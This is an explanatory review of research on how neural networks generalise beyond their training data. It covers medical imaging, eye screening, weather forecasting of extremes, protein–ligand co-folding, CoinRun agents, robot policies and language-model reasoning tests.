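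Keeping the hospital the same removes some of these differences, but not all. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. The virus, the patients and testing practice could all have changed in the meantime. The first score might also have come from a lucky split of the data, so the researchers redrew the training set 200 times to examine this.

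*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, reports that networks lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data in the worst case, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations. Lower specificity with steady sensitivity could mean that the shift raised all of a network's scores. If so, a new cut-off could restore much of the lost specificity. The review also found that training on data from several centres improved generalisation.

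### Eye screening in clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, performed well in tests before it reached the clinics. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) reports that, in a 2016 study, the system had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% on two separate validation sets.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics in Thailand. The main difficulty was that the system often gave no answer. Its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system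 rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

Withholding an answer on unfamiliar input is cautious, but accuracy on the accepted photographs would not reveal the drawbacks of rejecting the others. The researchers reduced these drawbacks by changing the procedure instead of the network. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs together with the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

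Accuracy itself held up well in a prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then measures their results. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The table compares the system with the regional retina specialists who checked its work. A separate panel of specialists supplied the correct answers.

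| Vision-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Only the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2016, which covered a broader category that includes milder disease. The trial excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed at all. Google, which developed the system, funded the trial together with a Bangkok hospital.

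Other eye-screening systems have worked outside the laboratory. The Croatian review describes a trial of IDx-DR, an American system, which had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 900 participants at ten primary-care sites. Zech and colleagues cite a study by Ting and co-workers in which networks that detect eye disease had AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals. Eye screening may be an easier case than chest X-rays because the photographs show a small, standard part of the body, though these studies did not test that explanation.

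Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) evaluates it after deployment, because changes in cameras, procedures or patients can affect a system that passed its original tests. The system's training images included three datasets from Indian hospitals, so the setting was not entirely new.

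Counting published failures is an unreliable way to estimate how often networks fail in new places. A network that fails at a new hospital makes a more interesting paper than one that keeps working, so successes probably go unreported more often. But companies have an incentive to publish successful trials of their own products.

### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

A network's average accuracy can stay the same at a new site while its errors become less evenly distributed between groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect one of three conditions or the absence of any finding, and varied the training method and settings. They measured fairness by the difference in the rate of missed disease between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40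 and those aged 80–100.

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose representations revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. Several corrections closed the gaps on Boston patients with little loss of AUC. These included group DRO, a reweighting method, and DANN, which trains the network so that a second classifier cannot recover the patient's group from its representation. For some tasks, the fairer networks were worse by other measures, such as calibration within each group.

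The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, which fits the accuracy-on-the-line pattern. Fairness did not transfer as reliably. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs paired with age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs paired with the combination of sex and race. Of 16 pairings of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

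A network that is fair where it was trained can become unfair elsewhere if the shift affects one group more than another. One network trained in California to recognise X-rays without findings had almost no gap between the sexes there. In Boston, its rate of wrongly clearing sick patients was higher than in California by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

When Yang and colleagues selected networks using only data from the home site, those that encoded the least about patients' groups had smaller gaps between groups at new sites, on average, than those with the smallest gap at home. DANN did best among the training methods. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, suggest. The comparison covers 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, too few for a rank test to give such values, so the test was presumably run on the 1,000 random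 resamples of them. Taking more resamples would shrink the p-values further without adding evidence about new hospitals.

The results for race are even narrower because only the Boston and California collections recorded it. Demographic information can also be a legitimate clue, as skin tone is for melanoma. Yang and colleagues argue that when sex is a cause of a disease, as it is for breast cancer, a network should rely on it as much as its true causal effect warrants.

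## Tests that withhold a whole regime from training: weather, molecules, games and robots

Field studies rarely isolate the cause of a failure, because several things change at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing one kind of case, such as the strongest storms, from the training data or altering it in the test. They also need a control, such as an otherwise identical network trained with the strong storms included. If that network forecasts strong storms well and the one trained without them does not, the storms were not simply too hard to forecast. Where retraining is too expensive, researchers can use a physical simulation to determine what should happen in the altered case.

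### Missing cyclones

AI weather models learn from reanalysis data, which combine past observations with a physical model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979–2015 to train 25 copies of FourCastNet. This network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and repeating the step gives a forecast for several days. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained five networks on each of these datasets:

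| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics (roughly Category 3 to 5 storms), a quarter of the data |
| Random | Another quarter of the data, with no strong cyclones in it |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with such low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

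The test used 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Networks trained on the full or random data forecast these storms fairly well but tended to underestimate their strength. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. If a storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988 hPa threshold when the forecast began, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

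The random dataset shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause this failure. Standard tests would not have revealed it, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, storm tracks and weak cyclones.

The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and were not removed. The networks were therefore not simply extrapolating beyond their training range. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how the storms work. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms at higher latitudes, so the same pressure occurs with different winds.

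Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped more. Networks trained without strong storms from one basin predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and many forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. The Western Pacific is a harder test than the North Atlantic because it accounts for about 51% of the strong cyclones removed worldwide, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic.

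The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relation. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure force towards the centre of a cyclone roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a given pressure level, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravitational acceleration and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. The reanalysis data satisfied this equation, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the networks had trained on strong cyclones. A network can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well without reproducing this balance, and enforcing the balance might not help with unseen storms.

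The gap between the training and test storms was at least 18 hPa, so the experiment does not rule out useful forecasts of a storm only slightly stronger than any in training. It also used just one relatively old model, which the researchers chose because retraining it took little compute.

Networks trained on strong cyclones can forecast them well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from atmospheric data and a worldwide database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide.

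### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the area's maximum of 33 mm in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

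A network could forecast such an event by extrapolating from weaker rain around Dubai, or by drawing on similar storms that had brought as much rain to other places, which the researchers call translocation. To test which of these GraphCast relied on, they changed its training data so that similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours, and trained the existing network further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

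This is good evidence that rainfall data from other places affect the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the network could not have extrapolated. The cyclone experiment removed storms, whereas this one kept them and gave them false rainfall totals. Even a network that could extrapolate would have learned from those totals that such storms bring at most 30 mm.

GraphCast also underestimated some events within its training range, so low forecasts of extremes are not always failures to extrapolate. For the five heaviest comparable rainfalls of 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, it predicted between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included a similar event with 126 mm. This is partly because these networks smooth out fine detail, and heavy rain is often very local.

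### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A value counted as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979–2017 at the same location in the same calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. Most of the AI models beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far a record was exceeded, as though their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

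In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is unfair. The AI models it tests learned to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES is a single simulated outcome. Suppose certain days have a 30% chance of a record 42 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 37.8 °C. A network that always forecasts this never predicts a record and is 4.2 °C too low whenever one occurs, even if nobody could know more than those probabilities.

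The objection can explain why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. If HRES had no better information in this example, it would forecast 42 °C on 30% of the record days and 36 °C on the rest. Its forecasts for those days would also average 37.8 °C, but their root-mean-square error would be larger, at 5.0 °C. HRES must therefore have had better information about the real records or a tendency to forecast extremes.

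Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, with and without a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not).

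| | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles also did better when the researchers checked forecasts against temperatures from 5,778 weather stations, though they still missed 50–52% of the records entirely, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. The results were mixed when the researchers used ERA5 as the reference. ERA5 and ECMWF's own analysis differ on which heat records occurred in 2022. One contains 622,799 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

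These results cover one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say the results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Forecasting a local record is also easier than forecasting a class of storm that is missing from the training data. A temperature that is unprecedented for London in July is common in hotter places, so a network may be able to forecast it from examples elsewhere, as GraphCast seems to have done for Dubai.

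### Altered binding sites

Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by attaching to a pocket in a protein, called the binding site. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 predict a protein's three-dimensional structure together with the position of its ligand. On PoseBusters V2, a common test set, AlphaFold3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases, or 93.2% if the user specifies the pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

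In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such predictions depend on the chemistry of the binding site. They took CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP, and replaced all eleven amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another used phenylalanine, whose bulk fills the pocket, and a third used amino acids with properties unlike the originals. They then used physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

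| Binding site | Bound in simulation | Predictions of four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | ATP in or near the pocket, entirely inside it for two models |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

The glycine test is less conclusive than the other two, because ATP often stayed bound in simulations too. The other two changes exposed clear errors, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with a ligand absent from that data. Three of the four models kept the ligand in nearly the same position after every change.

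AlphaFold3 did respond to some of the changes. Across 285 complexes, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of its high-confidence predictions. After the changes to the binding site, between 42% and 52% of its high-confidence predictions still had the ligand in the original position.

Masters and colleagues also altered ligands. They added methyl groups to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In simulations, glucose was bound 91% of the time when unaltered, 81% with one methyl group, and only 6% with two. AlphaFold3 moved the ligand out of the pocket gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers count as the expected response, although it was too early by their own simulation. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, the simulated molecule never kept its original position.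 AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved it part of the way out once the charge was high enough, and the other two models hardly moved it.

One explanation is that much of the input stays the same when eleven amino acids in a long protein are changed. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and use the results as clues to the structure, and the search will probably return the same relatives. The models may therefore contain some knowledge of chemistry that these clues override. They also have to place the ligand somewhere, and their training structures mostly show molecules that did bind. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) instead favours the explanation that co-folding models interpolate within their training data and do not adequately capture the physics.

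### Complexes unlike the training data

Drug developers also need predictions for real ligands that differ from known ones. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four co-folding models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cut-off. The study matched each complex to the most similar one in the training data, counting two complexes as similar only if their pockets, their ligands and the ligands' positions in the pockets were all alike. All four models were less accurate on complexes less like their training data.

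Unfamiliar complexes might be inherently harder, so the researchers also tested a physics-based docking program, which searches for the position where a ligand fits best. Given the protein's true ligand-bound shape, the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. This suggests that the unfamiliar complexes are not inherently harder, although the control is idealised because nobody has that shape before solving the structure.

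The researchers also tested how well copying could do. They took the ligand position from the most similar training complex, fitted the new ligand to it and made small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold3's accuracy when only the ligand's position was judged. AlphaFold3 may work differently internally, but success on familiar complexes doesn't require much more than copying. By the researchers' measure, 87% of the complexes in the PoseBusters set closely resemble a training example, which helps explain AlphaFold3's high scores there.

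About nine in ten of the models' pocket predictions passed the accuracy threshold, so the main difficulty was placing a ligand in a new position in a familiar pocket. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1, which made more of the test complexes familiar, but it was no more accurate at a given level of similarity to the training data. The models did somewhat better with ligands that occur in many different proteins, so examples of one ligand in varied settings may help more than additional data of the same kind.

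### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent is a neural network trained to choose moves that earn more reward. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

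The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: after a shift, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have run into enemies or got stuck. In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal. The chess book with red arrows has the same ambiguity, except that here the network learned a rule for acting.

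As a control, the researchers trained other agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often the coin was moved, the less often the agents missed it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents collected coins anywhere in the level even when the coin's position in training had varied only within the last fifth of it.

This differs from the cyclone result, where training on weaker cyclones did not prepare the network for stronger ones. A likely reason is that the agent needed no new skill to reach a coin in the middle of the level, since it already passed through there on its way to the end. Varying the coin's position only had to make the coin a better guide than the wall.

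The agent's behaviour does not show whether its network had represented the coin but not used it, or had never represented it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another training method led an agent to the correct goal. That agent continued to learn, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved.

### Robot policies

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects on a table, where the best models succeed more than 98% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on this test largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one aspect of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates of two models under its changes:

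| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performed much better with a new background than with a new starting position for the robot. A model could still succeed with a new background by repeating a memorised sequence of movements, but a new starting position requires different movements.

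A high success rate on reworded instructions is similarly ambiguous, because a model that ignored the instruction could still succeed by recognising the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time with reworded instructions on LIBERO's Object tasks but 53.2% on its Goal tasks, where the same scene can call for different actions and the model has to use the instruction. This pattern fits the memorisation argument, although the rewordings may also have been harder for the Goal tasks.

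Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model had a success rate of 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% under the LIBERO-Plus changes. The latter was 2.1 points above the next best model, π0.5. Its success rate with new starting positions was 96.2%. Changes in camera position and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. The comparison with OpenVLA-OFT tests generalisation only if neither model's training demonstrations included the altered conditions.

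Improvements also depend on the base model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares its new policies with baselines on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With the base model Ovis-U1, only the new policy succeeded on 71 tasks with a changed camera position, and only the baseline succeeded on 9. With another base model, Wan, the counts for camera changes were 31 and 28, and the largest gain was on tasks that changed the robot's position. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's results with its own performance on unaltered tasks under the same test procedure. This separates a loss of robustness from low skill on the unaltered tasks, which the OpenVLA success rates in the table cannot do.

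### Interpolation and repetition

The networks did best where training had included the same process in another setting, such as strong cyclones in another ocean or heavy rain from similar storms outside Dubai. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast may represent similar storms from different regions in similar ways. If so, it could forecast a storm unprecedented for Dubai by interpolating between its representations of familiar storms. Developers would then need to know what a network treats as similar to predict whether it will cope. Simple measures of similarity can mislead them. Proteins that share less than 40% of their sequence are commonly counted as different, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that such proteins can have the same pocket and bind a ligand in the same way.

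The models repeated their training examples most clearly in the tests with altered binding sites, where they often kept the ligand in place even though the changes had removed what made it bind. The robot results could have a similar explanation, but success rates alone do not show whether a policy repeated a memorised movement or failed in some other way. The cyclone forecasts moved back towards the strengths of the tropical storms in the training data, without copying a particular storm or interpolating successfully.

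These failures also need different repairs. The networks trained without strong cyclones had no examples of how such storms develop, so the missing knowledge would have to come from new data or from physics. The CoinRun agent could already reach most parts of a level and needed training on levels where the coin was not always next to the wall. It is unclear which repair would work for the co-folding models. Researchers could investigate by giving a model the altered protein without the database search results, or by training a probe on its representations to predict whether a ligand binds.

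## How language models behave when inputs move away from their training text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Outside researchers often can't see those collections or retrain the largest models without part of them, whereas developers of a weather network can remove the strongest storms from its training data and train it again. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on the language models' answers. Some relate accuracy to how often a word or task occurs in web text, and others test models on rewritten versions of familiar problems. A few train small models from scratch on artificial data so they can control exactly how the test inputs differ from the training data.

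### Word overlap in sentence pairs

One early result that closely resembles the work on images comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. That rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply the second.

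They tested this rule and two narrower ones on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs. Under the subsequence rule, the answer is "yes" if the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. The constituent rule also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its test pairs. The table shows how BERT did after training on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs.

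| Rule | MNLI pairs that fit it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but on pairs where the rules fail it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. About 95% of the relevant MNLI pairs fit the subsequence rule. The same share of birds in Waterbirds appear on their usual background, though nobody planted the correlation in MNLI. Many of the 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap rule also do little to discourage it. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model can fit them with a second shortcut, by treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

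People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers were right about 75% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no". Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. It misclassified every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places, yet McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg (2019), where the same model did well on a task that requires telling subjects from objects. Adding 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to almost 100%. But what it learned did not always transfer to templates that the researchers held back. In one test, all the added passive sentences had the answer "no". BERT's accuracy on passive sentences with the answer "yes" then fell from 100% to 0%, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

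### How common the words and tasks are

To build HANS, the researchers had to guess which rules the models were using, whereas a frequency study needs only counts from the training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied three models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB collection of text. They showed the models two solved examples and then asked them to multiply a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50.

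The largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly. The researchers ranked the first number in each problem by how often it occurs in the Pile, then compared accuracy on the most common tenth with accuracy on the rarest tenth. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the common numbers, so it must have been at least 77.6% for them and at most 22.4% for the rare ones. Even the rare numbers occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

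The gap was smaller for addition, which the model got right 88.2% of the time, at 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap was large with two solved examples but disappeared with eight. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gaps. Difficulty is one possible confounder, since numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply by.

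In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift.

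GPT-4 could not reliably apply a general decoding procedure, even though its results at shifts of 1 and 3 would suggest one in a person. How often a shift appears in text does not fully explain the results, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the text the researchers counted. They also had to use public collections as a stand-in for GPT-4's own training text.

The probability of the answer mattered too. On one cipher, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem:

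$$P(\text{output}|\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}|\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the cipher text favours the correct message over a more ordinary one by 50 to 1, but the ordinary message is 200 times as common in the training text. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the ordinary message. If the model decodes more reliably and the evidence rises to 5,000 to 1, the odds become 25 to 1 in favour of the correct message. The researchers claim only that the network's errors should follow this pattern, not that it computes the two factors separately.

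Models trained to reason show weaker effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the group's earlier tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%). A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

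The model also wrote far more before answering on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. The amount of text could reveal any remaining effect of frequency in newer models whose accuracy on such questions is too close to perfect to show it.

### Rewritten school maths problems

A model might do well on a published test because its training text included similar questions or the test itself. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

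Scores varied between sets by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not reason formally, because every version of a question requires the same steps. But the scores of any model that makes errors will vary somewhat. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, chance alone will typically spread its scores on 50 such sets over about 18 points. The spread is smaller if some questions are consistently easier than others, so a range of 12 to 15 points is not surprising.

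Comparing accuracy on the original and rewritten questions gives stronger evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the centre of their range on the rewritten versions. If each model were equally likely to score above or below the centre, 21 or more would score above it about once in 2,200 tries. Some models may have scored higher because they saw the originals in training. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so most would also score higher if those questions happened to be slightly easier.

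Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. This is consistent with memorisation, since a memorised answer stays correct when "Oliver" becomes "James" but not when 44 becomes 47. Harder arithmetic could also explain the difference, but the researchers kept the numbers close to the original ranges and report that the models could still handle them. For some models, including GPT-4o, the overall drop in accuracy from the original questions was negligible.

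The largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause made little difference for several of them, although some weaker models improved considerably.

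Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest the models had mostly trained on problems that contained only necessary information. Using every number in the question would be a shortcut, like using the background to identify a bird. But people also expect the details in a maths problem to matter, and some might subtract the small kiwis as well. A comparison with human answers, like the one for HANS, would show to what extent the errors are specific to language models.

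Phi-3-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Testing models on new versions of a question is still useful, because researchers can generate those versions after a model's training has ended.

### Small models trained on letter puzzles

With commercial models, nobody outside the company can say exactly how far a test question is from the training text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial puzzles. In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Here, each step applies one of two operations to a short string of letters:

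- *Rotate* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
- *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

On combinations of operations that they had trained on, the models got every step and answer right. On new combinations, the results depended on which combinations were missing:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps right | Answer right |
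|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate only | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models seem to have repeated the familiar order. A model asked to shift and then rotate APPLE would write NCCYR and then CCYRN. The first step should have been PPLEA, but the final answer is right because the two operations give the same result in either order. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the right procedure. In the first two rows, the models apparently performed the first operation correctly and then applied the wrong second one, so a correct first step does not guarantee a correct answer.

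After training on four-letter strings, the models also could not solve puzzles with three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters so that their answers had four. These failures occurred in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Two larger existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar trends after further training on the puzzles.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of their tests can't support such a broad claim. The models scored 0% in the conditions described as fully or partly out-of-distribution, but those tests used an operation that never appeared in training, so the models could not have learned what it does. The tests of new combinations are fairer because the models were trained on both operations. Even so, a model trained on three combinations of two operations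 can fit the data by treating each pair as a single task, without learning each operation separately. A better test would train models on many operations and withhold a few of their combinations.

They also prove a bound on the average loss after a shift:

$$R_{test} \le \hat R_{train} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{train}$ is the average training loss, $B$ the largest possible loss on one example, $n$ the number of training examples and $1-\delta$ the confidence level. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the training and test puzzles do not overlap, $\Delta = 1$ and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. Like the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, it is then compatible with both complete success and complete failure.

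The models recovered quickly when trained on a little new data. In one experiment, adding 0.015% of the unseen puzzles to further training was generally enough for a model to solve that kind of puzzle. This resembles CoinRun, where slightly varying the coin's position changed what the agent learned.

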